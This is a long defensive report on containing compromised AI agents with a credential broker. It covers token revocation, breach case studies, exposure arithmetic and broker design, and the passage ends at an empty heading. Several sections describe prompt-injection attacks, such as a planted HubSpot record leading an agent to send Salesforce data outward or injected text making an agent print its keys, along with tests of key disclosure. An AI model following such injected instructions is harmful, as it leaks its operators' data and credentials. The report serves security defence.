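# Containing a Compromised AI Agent by Revoking Its Token at a Credential Broker

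## How AI agents hold credentials and why one compromise spreads

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action and ordinary code carries it out. Companies use agents to answer customers, change software, query databases and send mail. Most of this work uses services that require credentials, which are secret strings that prove identity. An agent is compromised when an attacker controls its actions or its credentials. Its operator then has to take away its ability to act, preferably without stopping everything else that runs beside it. One way is to store the real credentials in a separate service, called a credential broker, and give the agent a single token that works only there. Revoking that token cuts the agent off from every service it reaches through the broker.

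### From model output to a call on a service

A language model produces output but doesn't run operations itself. According to *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the developer gives the model a list of operations it can request, called tools, and the input format for each. When the model picks a tool, it outputs a structured block with the tool's name and arguments. The developer's application reads the block, runs the operation (such as a database query or web request) and returns the result to the model, which picks another tool or finishes. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead.

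The application uses the credential when it runs the operation. The model does not need to see the credential, because it works from the tool's description and the result. Operators often store these credentials in environment variables, which are named settings a program can read while it runs, or in a file on the same machine.

An agent's call looks like any other to the service that receives it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets digital identity standards, treats an agent as one more client application and describes its tools as often wrapping existing web interfaces. Many agents reach those interfaces through an intermediate server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools. When South wrote, MCP did not yet fully standardise how that server should log in to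 the final service, so developers often built their own login methods. As a result, the agent, the intermediate server, or both can end up holding real keys.

### Keys, bearer tokens and OAuth

An API key is the simplest of these credentials. A service generates a long random string, the customer copies it into a program, and the program sends it with each request. Many API keys have no expiry date.

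Most API keys behave as bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without having to prove possession of a further cryptographic key. A service that relies on the token alone therefore cannot distinguish the agent from a thief.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one application access to their account at another service without handing over the password. Once the user agrees, an authorisation server issues an access token, which represents that permission along with its scope and duration. Jones and Hardt's sample response contains an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. When a service rejects an access token as expired, the application sends the refresh token to the authorisation server, which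 returns a new access token and sometimes a new refresh token; the developer guide *Refresh Tokens* describes this exchange. Someone who steals only the access token in the sample can use it for an hour at most, but someone who steals the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens for as long as the refresh token remains valid. Some servers also require the application's own credentials before they issue a new token.

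A credential can stop working through expiry, revocation, or rotation. A token expires automatically when its time to live (TTL) runs out. Revocation invalidates an issued credential before it expires. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one, which requires updating every legitimate user of it and disabling the old one, and the work grows with the number of keys. Under the bearer-token standard, a service returns the same error code for expired and revoked tokens, and the client may then request another token and try again. Revoking a stolen access token therefore achieves very little if the refresh token remains valid.

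### Tricked, taken over or copied

An attacker can exploit an agent's permissions by feeding it text, taking over the machine it runs on, or copying its credential and using it elsewhere. These attacks require different responses, and stopping the agent works reliably only against the first.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 128 papers on agent security in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. They describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent retrieves and follows. The description of a third-party tool can also carry such instructions. The attacker never holds a credential, because the agent makes the harmful calls itself, with valid keys and from its usual machine. Kolhe (2026), an employee of the identity company Okta, gives a hypothetical case in *AI Security* of an agent with access to two customer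 databases, HubSpot and Salesforce. A malicious record in HubSpot instructs the agent to forward sales data from Salesforce to an outside address. The agent reads the instruction with one credential and carries it out with another, so a weakness in one system exposes data in the other. Stopping the agent's process ends the leak but does not recover data already sent.

An attacker who takes over the host gains more access, because they can read and copy the environment variables, the configuration files and usually the program's memory. Kim and colleagues rate attackers inside the agent's own components as the most severe threat but a less practical one. The breach at Vercel, described below, began with password-stealing malware on one employee's computer, so attackers can gain deep access by ordinary means. Killing the agent's process on such a machine leaves the attacker in control of the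 machine and in possession of the credentials.

The survey sorts attackers by the access they have to the agent at the time of the attack, and a thief with a copied token needs none. The thief can send the token from another computer, and the service will accept it because its check doesn't depend on the agent running. The thief's requests will still succeed even if the operator stops the agent, wipes its server and withdraws its model. After its breach, Vercel (2026), a company that hosts web applications, warned customers that deleting a project or a whole account was not enough, since the stolen secrets might still give access to their production systems.

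Prompt injection can also lead to credential theft. If an agent can run shell commands on a machine that holds its keys, an attacker can use injected text to instruct it to print those keys in a message the attacker will read. An operator who notices odd behaviour therefore cannot safely assume that the compromise is confined to the running process. In this report, "kill switch" therefore means a control that removes an agent's authority to act, whether or not its process or model keeps running.

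### Three keys or one token

An agent that maintains a company's software might change code at a code host, send reports through a mail service and look up records in a database, using a separate key for each. If all three keys are stored in the agent's environment variables, an attacker who copies those variables can use all three services. The agent's blast radius, meaning the systems, data and actions that one compromise puts within an attacker's reach, therefore covers all three. The operator must then disable and replace the key at each service separately. A nightly backup job that shares the database key will fail until somebody gives it the new one, and if the operator overlooks the mail key, the attacker can keep sending mail.

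A broker outside the agent's control can instead hold the three keys, the downstream credentials, while the agent holds one agent token. To send a report, the agent's application sends the request and the token to the broker, which checks the token and makes the call with the mail key. An attacker who copies the environment variables then gets only the agent token.

Until someone revokes that token, an attacker who steals it may be able to do through the broker whatever the agent could do, so the initial blast radius may be no smaller than it would be without the broker. The broker makes the operator's response simpler, because a single revocation there cuts off the token's access to the code host, the mail service and the database. If the three keys never left the broker, nobody has to replace them, and the backup job runs that night as usual. Other agents have their own tokens and keep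 working. All of this depends on the agent having no copy of a key and no way to reach the services except through the broker.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Two large breaches show what happens when integration tokens, which connect one company's product to another's, are stolen. Both began at firms that sold AI agents, but neither involved a model misbehaving or following an injected instruction. They provide evidence about credentials, but neither tested a credential broker.

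Drift is a chat agent that companies place on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let clients connect it by OAuth to Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records, and Drift's systems stored the resulting tokens. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant, the incident-response firm Salesloft hired, found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the clients' OAuth tokens.

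The data thefts followed, running from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker exported large volumes of records from many companies' Salesforce systems and searched them for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News that more than 700 organisations were potentially impacted, which is the best-known figure for the breach's reach (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). Some retellings, including Kolhe's, omit "potentially". Kolhe's article explains that the damage spread so widely because each organisation's systems validated the stolen tokens separately and no shared mechanism existed to pass on a warning.

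On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. The Salesforce tokens had remained usable for 12 days after the first known misuse. The revocation was quick and central, and individual clients did not have to find or replace those tokens before the access ended. An operator would want a broker to be able to revoke tokens in the same way.

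However, it reached only the tokens that the two companies knew to be at risk. The attacker had also stolen tokens for a separate product feature, Drift Email, and used them on 9 August to open a very small number of Google Workspace mail accounts. On 28 August, 19 days later, Larsen and colleagues reported that Google had revoked those tokens. Until that update, Salesloft had said that clients without a Salesforce connection were unaffected.

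API keys took longer still to deal with because Salesloft could not revoke them. Clients who had connected Drift to other services by API key had to disable the key at each provider, so how soon a key stopped working depended on how fast the client acted. When Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, it had already invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens by rotating the client keys that it managed centrally, but it was still urging clients to disable their API keys.

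Cloudflare (2025), a victim that runs network services for other companies, published a timeline precise almost to the second. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce system late on 12 August, took some case data on 13 August, and explored for several days, with a pause of nearly 48 hours. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and then deleted the export job. The central revocation came on 20 August, when it could only prevent further use of the token, and Cloudflare heard about the incident on 23 August. Revoking the token on 15 August would have stopped the main export, but not the theft on 13 August.

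Customers had pasted secrets into the support cases that were stolen. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It rotated all of them, though it saw no suspicious use of any. It also disconnected every third-party product from its Salesforce system and gave each one new secrets before reconnecting it. Cloudflare would have had to do all of this even if Salesloft had revoked the original token a few minutes after the export.

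The Drift breach also weakens the case for brokers. One intrusion gave the attackers access to hundreds of companies because one vendor held tokens for all of them, and a broker gathers credentials in one place too.

### Vercel and Context.ai, disclosed in April 2026

The second breach spread from Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers. Context.ai had released a consumer product in June 2025 whose AI agents built documents and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions.

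Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, traces the breach to about February 2026, when the Lumma Stealer malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer and stole passwords and tokens. In March the attacker used these to enter Context.ai's AWS environment and copied OAuth tokens belonging to the product's users. The attacker used one of those tokens to enter the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, then reached the employee's Vercel account and Vercel's internal systems, and read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

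Customers commonly keep database passwords, payment keys and cloud keys in such variables, and Trend Micro puts the usual number at 10 to 30 per project. Most of the people who had to rotate these credentials had no dealings with Context.ai. Vercel said the breach affected a limited subset of its customers, later added a small number of accounts, and gave no total. It disclosed the breach on 19 April and closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

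Context.ai had noticed the intruder in March. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the AWS environment that served the product. It did not learn until 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the servers could not by itself invalidate tokens that had already been copied. Changing the employee's password would not have been a reliable fix either, because OAuth tokens of this kind survive password changes, as Trend Micro points out.

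Neither company's bulletin gives the date the stolen Google token stopped working, so how long it was usable is uncertain. Trend Micro's timeline puts the token's theft and first use in March, and the attacker's movement through Vercel's systems in March and April. Trend Micro's figure of about two months covers the whole intrusion, from the malware infection to the public disclosure, so it is little help in estimating how long any one token worked.

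The keys taken from Vercel's customers may also have circulated for some time. One customer reported that OpenAI warned him on 10 April about a leaked API key that, he said, had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single public report, not a forensic finding. If the report is right, at least one key had already leaked nine days before Vercel told its customers to start replacing their keys.

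## Estimating the damage with and without a broker

A broker makes revocation faster, so the harm it prevents depends on how much of an incident the operator spends revoking. In the Drift breach, faster revocation would have saved hours at most. According to Salesloft's 20 August notice, quoted in Krebs on Security (2025), the company detected the breach and revoked access on the same day. Nearly all of the 12 days between the first known misuse and the revocation passed before the detection.

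### Four delays at each service

Exposure, as used here, is the time during which an attacker can use stolen access, added up over all the services that the access opens. One service open for one hour makes one service-hour. The time at each service has four parts:

- Detection runs from the theft until the operator notices something wrong.
- Decision runs from then until someone with the authority to do so orders the revocation.
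- Revocation is the work of disabling the credential.
- Propagation is the wait until every enforcement point, meaning each component that allows or refuses calls, acts on the change. It can take almost no time or last until the token expires, depending on the kind of token.

Exposure = the sum, over all services, of (detection + decision + revocation + propagation)

If the delays are the same for every service, the operator can add them and multiply by the number of services. This doesn't work when a person handles the keys one at a time, because each service stays open until the person has dealt with its key and all the earlier ones. If each of n keys takes r hours, the total waiting time across all services is r × n(n + 1) / 2 hours, so doubling the number of services roughly quadruples it.

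The count should include every service the stolen credentials give access to, even those the agent doesn't normally use. Krebs on Security reported a Google warning that the Drift attackers held valid tokens not just for Salesforce but for hundreds of other services that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Amazon S3 and OpenAI.

### An example with 20 agents and 8 services

Suppose a company runs 20 agents that share one key for each of 8 services. An attacker copies one agent's environment variables, which contain all 8 keys. The company notices after 2 hours and immediately starts rotating the keys by hand, one at a time, taking 30 minutes for each. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

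The two hours before detection add 8 × 2 = 16 service-hours. During the rotation, the first key works for another half hour, the second for an hour and the eighth for four hours, which adds 0.5 + 1 + ... + 4 = 18, for a total of 34 service-hours. Each of the other 19 agents also needs 8 new keys, which makes 152 updates. Thirty minutes per key leaves about a minute and a half for each update, even if creating the new key and disabling the old one take no time, so manual rotation would probably take longer than assumed here.

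If the 8 keys sit in a broker and each agent has its own token, the operator can revoke one token, and 5 seconds later the broker refuses every call made with it. That adds 8 × 5 = 40 service-seconds to the 16 service-hours of detection. The broker removes 18 of the 34 service-hours and all 152 updates, but about 16 service-hours remain because revocation doesn't shorten detection. Noticing the theft after 1 hour instead of 2 would save 8 service-hours with or without a broker.

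The example leaves out the decision. A 30-minute discussion about whether to act would add 4 service-hours in either case.

### Comparing the broker with better key management

Almost any change would improve on having twenty agents share eight keys. A company could get much of the benefit without a broker.

The quickest change is to disable all 8 keys before issuing any replacements. If disabling a key takes 2 minutes, the attacker gets 2 + 4 + ... + 16 = 72 service-minutes after detection instead of 18 service-hours. However, because the keys are shared, the other 19 agents also lose each service until its new key arrives. If the whole job still takes 30 minutes per key, each of those agents loses nearly 18 service-hours of access.

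Giving each agent its own key for each service removes that choice. After a theft, the operator disables 8 keys without interrupting any other agent. At 2 minutes per key, the total is again 72 service-minutes. The company has 160 keys to manage, though, and not every service will issue a separate key for each agent.

The company could instead keep the shared keys and write software that rotates all 8 at once. If the rotation takes 5 minutes, the exposure after detection is 8 × 5 = 40 service-minutes.

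| Arrangement | Exposure before detection | Exposure after detection | Total | Effect on the other 19 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared keys, rotated by hand | 16 h | 18 h | 34 h | 152 key updates |
| Shared keys, disabled first and then replaced by hand | 16 h | 72 min | 17 h 12 min | 152 key updates and nearly 18 service-hours of lost access each |
| Shared keys, rotated by software in parallel | 16 h | 40 min | 16 h 40 min | 152 key updates, made by software |
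| Separate keys, disabled by hand | 16 h | 72 min | 17 h 12 min | None |
| Broker with one token per agent | 16 h | 40 s | 16 h 40 s | None |

*Exposure is in service-time: one hour at each of two services counts as two hours.*

The other 19 agents keep running in the last two arrangements because each agent has its own credential. Giving each agent its own credential doesn't require a broker. If all 20 agents shared one token at a broker, revoking it would stop the attacker in 5 seconds, but it would also stop the other 19 agents until each had a new token.

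The broker itself provides a single place to revoke an agent's access, and it prevents the attacker from obtaining the downstream keys. A company with separate keys could get the first benefit by writing a script that disables an agent's 8 keys together, perhaps within seconds. The script would need a complete list of keys and administrative access to all 8 services, so it would also concentrate risk in one place, as a broker does. If a company already has a tested script like this, a broker reduces exposure after detection very little. For that company, the better reason to use a broker is that the downstream keys never reach the agent's machine.

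In *How to revoke AI agent access in one place*, Dodds (2026) makes the stronger claim that revocation speed depends directly on how many places hold access. The post appeared on the blog of Kody, a broker product it recommends, and gives no measured times. The software row in the table is a counterexample, since its keys are in many places and rotation still takes 5 minutes. Dodds also argues that people hesitate to revoke a shared key because that breaks other agents. This seems plausible, and if it is right, per-agent identity also shortens the decision. An hour of hesitation over 8 services adds 8 service-hours, far more than the gap between the last two rows.

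### What service-hours leave out

Counting service-hours assumes that every service and every hour are equally harmful. An operator can correct for differences between services by giving each one a weight. Suppose the customer database matters ten times as much as each of the other 7 services. If the operator rotates its key first, the total for manual rotation is 22.5 weighted service-hours. If the operator rotates it last, the total is 54. When all the keys take equally long to rotate, the operator should start with the most valuable.

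Hours are harder to correct for, because the harm doesn't always grow steadily with time. In 2025 an attacker exported Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Once a thief has copied everything valuable from a service, cutting off access an hour sooner recovers nothing, although it still protects records added later. The measure works better for an attacker who is sending fraudulent mail or deleting files, since each extra hour does more harm.

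A key the operator overlooks has a much larger effect than either, because it stays usable after everyone believes the incident is over. One missed key that works for another 18 days adds 432 service-hours, 24 times as many as slow rotation adds in the example.

### Rotations that missed a key

Missed keys have caused intrusions, including one at Cloudflare, which has a large security staff. In October 2023 an attacker broke into Okta's systems and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them but missed four out of thousands: an access token and three service accounts, which are accounts that programs use. Staff wrongly believed they were unused.

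The attacker did not try the stolen credentials until 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach. Cloudflare already knew about the breach and could have made the credentials useless by completing its rotation in those weeks. The attacker entered Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker on 15 November, and later copied 76 source code repositories to the Cloudflare server that ran those tools. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the copies left that server, so it treated them as stolen.

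On 23 November the attacker added one of the stolen accounts to an administrators' group, which triggered an automated alert two minutes later, at 16:00. Staff began investigating at 16:12 and disabled the account at 16:35. Detection took nine days from the first probing, while decision and revocation together took 35 minutes. Deciding and revoking in 5 seconds would have saved about half an hour but would not have ended the intrusion. The attacker had also created a second account, which staff found 48 minutes later, and installed a remote-control program, which they removed the next day.

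Cloudflare then rotated all of its production credentials, more than 5,000. At the 30 minutes per key assumed above, one person would need 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Cloudflare put a large part of its technical staff on the wider clean-up, which ran until 5 January and included forensic checks on 4,893 systems, so we can't infer from it how long a single rotation took.

A broker probably would not have prevented this. Two of the four credentials let outside products, Moveworks and Smartsheet, connect to Cloudflare's systems. A broker for a company's own agents would not normally carry that traffic, and an operator can use the broker to cut off only the access that passes through it.

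Aqua Security, which maintains the free security scanner Trivy, had a similar failure in 2026. In late February, attackers took a privileged access token from the automated system that builds and releases Trivy. The maintainers disclosed the incident and rotated credentials on 1 March. Aqua Security acknowledged in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker kept access through credentials that still worked.

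Eighteen days later the attacker used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also altered 76 of the 77 version labels on a related component, so that other companies' build systems ran code that stole their credentials. Aqua Security says its team contained the attack about three hours after it began, but GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) lists the altered component as exposed for about 12 hours. On 22 March the attacker returned, published more malicious files and made internal code public.

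The vulnerability database OSV describes a different weakness in the same rotation. According to its *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), the maintainers did not revoke all the credentials at once, so the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal newly issued secrets during the few days the rotation lasted. OSV presents this as a possibility, so it remains unclear whether the attacker stole new credentials, kept old ones, or did both.

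The same thing could happen in the 20-agent example. If the attacker still controls the host when the operator delivers new keys to it, the attacker gets those too, so the operator has to remove the attacker's access before issuing replacements. Revoking a token at a broker follows this order because it cuts off access without creating new downstream keys. The compromised agent should not get a new token until its machine is clean.

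These cases are better evidence that rotation is often incomplete than that it is slow. They can't provide a failure rate, because they come from published accounts of failure and companies rarely write about rotations that went well. A rough calculation still shows why completeness matters. Suppose an operator overlooks each key with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. A rotation of 8 keys then misses at least one about 15% of the time. If each missed key works for another 18 days, missed keys add an average of 8 × 0.02 × 432, or about 69 service-hours. That is nearly four times the 18 service-hours due to slow work.

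Both inputs are guesses. Cloudflare's error rate was well under 1%, and its four misses were not independent, because they all came from one mistaken belief. But even a rate that low misses a few credentials out of thousands. A broker reduces the immediate job from eight revocations to one, but only if no copies of the keys exist elsewhere. Dodds sets the same condition for Kody, saying the customer must have moved each key in and deleted the old copies.

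### Klue, June 2026

Klue revoked access quickly, but its customers still lost data. The company sells market intelligence and connects to its customers' Salesforce systems through OAuth. On 11 June 2026 an attacker inserted code into Klue's integration service using a stolen GitHub personal access token, which lets a program act for one GitHub user. The code collected the customers' Salesforce access and refresh tokens, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026).

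According to Huntress (2026), a security company among the affected customers, the attack started with a "long-disused but still active credential" that Klue had created for a prototype and never retired. BetaKit relays a report that it dated from a limited pilot in 2022. CrowdStrike, the security firm that Klue hired, could not establish how the attacker first obtained the GitHub token. Klue had not missed it in a known rotation, and could hardly have rotated it in response to a theft that nobody had noticed. An expiry date would have helped more. Klue has since blocked tokens of this kind and moved to credentials that expire automatically.

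Klue says that Salesforce alerted it to the breach on 12 June, while *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a customer, ReliaQuest, noticed first and alerted Klue. Klue says it disabled the affected servers and the GitHub tokens and rotated the OAuth credentials that same morning. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) reports that Klue removed Salesforce access on 12 June but revoked all customers' OAuth credentials on 13 June. Datadog's earliest trace of the attacker is from 12:56 UTC on 11 June. By either account, the attacker had Salesforce access for roughly a day.

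That was long enough for the attacker's scripts to query contacts, sales opportunities, support cases and other records in bulk. Revoking the tokens could not undo the losses at Tines, a software company, or at Huntress. Kinsella (2026) reports in *The impact of the Klue breach on Tines and our customers* that Tines found no unauthorised access after 12 June, but the attacker had already reached its customer and sales records. Huntress found its own data on the attackers' website on 22 June.

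Central revocation did protect customers who found out later. On 17 June, five days after Klue cut the connection, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future confirmed that the attacker had reached its Salesforce data. If Klue had been unable to cut the connection centrally and Recorded Future had waited for that confirmation before revoking the token, the stolen token could have worked for another five days, or 120 service-hours at a single service.

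The central cut-off also disrupted customers' integrations. Klue deactivated the OAuth credentials of all its customers and suspended integrations with nine services, including HubSpot, Zoom and Google Drive. Salesforce separately disabled the Klue app for everyone who had installed it, although its *Security Advisory* says that the activity may have exposed data belonging to only a subset of customers. Each customer had its own token, but the attacker had compromised the service that held them all, so separate identities could not limit the disruption.

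### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

None of these companies published a time per key, so an operator should measure it. The operator can rotate one shared key in a drill and record the revocation time, which runs until the last legitimate user has the new key and the old one fails. The drill may also reveal users that nobody had listed. Listing the credentials that each agent can read gives the number of services.

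Detection time is the hardest figure to estimate and usually the one that matters most, so it is worth trying several values. If the company in the example took nine days to notice a theft, as Cloudflare did in 2023, the delay alone would add 1,728 service-hours of exposure, and replacing manual rotation with a broker would remove about 1% of the total. If the company noticed within 10 minutes, the delay would add only 80 service-minutes, and the broker would remove about 93%. A company that is slow to detect intrusions will reduce its exposure more by improving its monitoring than by building a broker, though the broker would still spare it the 152 key updates.

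## Routing every credentialed call through one broker

Revoking an agent's token at the broker cuts the agent off completely only if the broker handles each call without showing the agent a downstream credential and the operator closes every other route to the services.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the software-maintenance agent from the earlier example needs to mail a report. Its application writes an ordinary request to the mail service but puts a placeholder, such as $MAIL_KEY, where the key would go. The application then sends the request to the broker along with its agent token. The broker uses the placeholder to determine which key to insert and where. Someone who copies the placeholder alone can't use it to access the mail service.

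OpenAI's *Shell* documents a tool that lets models run commands. Developers can register a secret under a name and a web domain. The model and the programs it runs receive only the name, as a placeholder. A separate process substitutes the real value only in requests to approved destinations. In the healthcare design in *Caging the Agents* (2026), the agent instead sends its request with no key or placeholder to a local address, where a proxy adds the right key.

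The broker has several checks to make before it uses the key. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype that makes them in a fixed order. A broker built on the same lines works like this:

1. It authenticates the agent by matching the token to a known agent and session. In CapSeal, which runs on the agent's own machine, the operating system also tells the broker which process is calling.
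2. It rejects repeated calls. Each call carries a rising sequence number, a one-time random value and a timestamp, so an attacker can't record a call and send it again.
3. It checks the token's status, and refuses the call if someone has revoked the token, the token has expired or the agent has used up its quota.
4. It applies the policy, which sets out what this agent may do.
5. It checks the details of the request, including the destination, the size and the format of the contents. It also refuses any login header that the agent has added itself.
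6. It inserts the downstream credential and forwards the request to the service.
7. It removes secrets from the reply and returns the rest to the agent.
8. It logs the call.

Revocation takes effect at the third step, before the broker accesses the downstream key, so a revoked agent's call fails without putting the key at risk. A call that has already reached the sixth step will normally finish, so a long database export may continue after the operator revokes the token.

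The destination check in the fifth step protects the key. If the broker inserted keys into any request, a hijacked agent could address a request to the attacker's server, and the broker would send the key there. Jin and colleagues reject a general-purpose proxy for this reason. Their broker ties each permission to a method, host and path, and can require the request body to follow a set format.

The seventh step matters because some services repeat what they receive. The example in OpenAI's documentation sends a key to httpbin.org, a test site that returns the headers of each request, so the reply could carry the real key back to the model unless something removed it. A search for the exact key would miss a copy that the service had encoded. Approving only a few destinations is therefore safer than relying on the broker to remove the key from every reply.

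In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026), an instructor at the security-training organisation SANS Institute, proposes logging the agent, the time, the decision, the service and action, and any person who approved the request. The broker would issue no credentials while the log is unavailable.

Some products that resemble brokers approve or deny a call but don't make it. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built and tested a gateway that normally works this way, leaving the agent's own software to make the call. That software still needs the key, and an attacker who controls the software can ignore a denial. In an optional mode, the gateway inserts the key after approval and forwards the call itself. Operators need this mode if they want revocation to work against a hijacked host.

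The checks take little time. On one machine, CapSeal added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a remote command. A broker elsewhere on the network would also add travel time, but few users would notice because the model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether prompts could make an agent reveal its key. Both comparison systems, which had direct access to a web key, disclosed it in every trial, while CapSeal never did. The researchers then tried to make the agent use credentials for forbidden actions, but this failed even on the systems without a broker. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a broker hides keys, but it doesn't show whether the broker's other checks prevent misuse.

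### Three broker models

Hartman's draft compares three models a broker can use to give an agent access. The draft is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It is not a standard itself, and it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The comparison is still useful because the three models behave very differently after revocation.

In the proxy gateway model, the broker makes every call itself, as in the sequence above. In token minting, the broker uses the long-lived key to get a temporary token from the service and gives that token to the agent, which calls the service directly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub all offer ways to create such tokens. In credential wrapping, the broker gives the agent the real key and schedules the key to be revoked when the task ends.

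| Model | What the agent receives | What the broker sees | After the operator revokes the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gateway | No downstream credential | Every call | The next call fails |
| Token minting | A temporary token for the service | Requests for tokens | The agent gets no new tokens, but those it holds may work until they expire |
| Credential wrapping | The real key | The request for the key | The key works until someone disables it at the service |

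Only the proxy can refuse the next call, because every call passes through it. With token minting, calls no longer pass through the broker once it has issued the token. The broker can ask the service to revoke the token early, if the service allows that, but Hartman acknowledges that some delay will always remain because services store earlier authorisation decisions and lose network connections.

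In the earlier example of 8 services, a proxy that acts on a revocation within 5 seconds leaves 40 service-seconds of exposure after detection. If the broker instead mints tokens that last 60 seconds, an attacker who requests one for each service just before the revocation takes effect has up to 65 seconds at each service, or 8 minutes and 40 seconds in total. With one-hour tokens, the total rises to just over 8 service-hours, far more than the 72 service-minutes of exposure if the company disables 8 separate keys by hand. A broker that mints long-lived tokens can therefore be worse for containment than having no broker.

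Hartman nevertheless recommends token minting wherever the service supports it, because a proxy adds a second network trip to every call, can become a bottleneck, stops all the agents if it fails, and has to handle every service's request format. These are good reasons if an agent moves large files or makes thousands of calls a second. But the proxy is the better default for an operator who mainly wants to cut off a compromised agent. Minting can be reserved for services that need the speed and accept tokens lasting about a minute.

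Hartman's case for minting also depends on whether the attacker has copied a token or taken control of the agent. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes an agent that reads cloud metrics, queries a database, creates support tickets and sends messages, requesting a new token for each job. Hartman argues that an attacker who compromises it through prompt injection gets only a metrics token that lasts less than a minute, because the other three tokens don't exist yet. That holds if the attacker has only copied the token, but an attacker who controls the agent can have it request the other three, and the broker will approve any request that looks routine. The tokens' short life limits the damage after revocation, but until then the agent can keep requesting more.

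Credential wrapping is the weakest model, and Hartman advises against it for new systems. If the scheduled revocation fails, the agent or a thief can keep using the key indefinitely. Revoking the key also interrupts any other agent that shares it.

Real systems often mix the models. Anthropic describes a proxy for its hosted agents that accepts a token tied to the session and handles calls to custom tools. For the version-control program Git, the system instead uses each repository's access token when it sets up the agent's workspace, so the agent can send and fetch code without handling the token. Revoking the session token might not stop Git access in a design like this. Operators should list which model each service uses, because services outside the proxy need their own revocation step.

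### One identity per agent

First, each agent must have its own token, so that revoking it stops no other agent. Separate tokens also let the broker's log show which agent made each call. Two agents can end up sharing a token unnoticed if a developer starts the second by copying the first one's configuration.

An operator can look for shared tokens by searching the broker's log for a token used from two machines, although an agent that has legitimately moved between servers produces the same pattern. A more reliable test is to revoke one agent's token during a quiet period and confirm that this agent loses access to every service while the others keep working.

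Where the broker runs also affects how easily an operator can revoke an agent's access. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* runs beside each agent, and each copy holds all the downstream credentials. The agent never sees the credentials, but an operator with 20 agents would have 20 proxies to control and 20 copies of the credentials. To revoke one agent's access, the operator has to either find and disable that agent's proxy or have every proxy check a central list of revoked agents.

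### No downstream secrets on the agent's host

A downstream key left on the agent's machine still works after the broker revokes the agent's token. The audit behind *Caging the Agents* found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user of the machine could read, and in the settings files of individual projects. Moving keys into a broker doesn't delete these copies. It is safest to replace each key when moving it into the broker, so that any forgotten copy stops working.

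The agent still needs a credential to identify itself. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide to isolating agents, recommends a credential broker but notes that code written by the agent can read the environment key, which only permits connecting the workspace to OpenAI. The agent token should be similarly limited, since the operator must assume that an attacker can copy it.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 checks that an operator could copy. They work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own vault, which adds credentials to agents' requests. From inside the agent's environment, they searched 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the places where systems usually attach secrets. They also called the internal addresses from which programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can obtain credentials.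 They found no keys, and the calls timed out.

Other checks tested whether the vault sent the agent's GitHub key to the wrong sites. Three test sites that repeat the requests they receive returned no credential. A call to OpenAI's service failed because it carried no login, so the vault had not sent the key there. A call to GitHub succeeded, which was essential to the test because an environment with no network connection would also leak nothing.

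All 16 checks gave the expected result, but they cover one product on one day. Kenney and colleagues searched mainly for common key formats, so they could have missed an unusual one. An operator can do better by searching a copy of the agent's disk for the exact keys the broker holds. Kenney and colleagues also didn't test redirects, in which an approved site sends the request on to another address. An operator should check that the broker doesn't send the key to the new address.

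The connection to FRED, an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. The failure didn't expose the key, but a developer in a hurry might fix such a fault by copying the key back to the agent's machine. It therefore makes sense to run the search after changing a connection as well as at installation.

### No other network route

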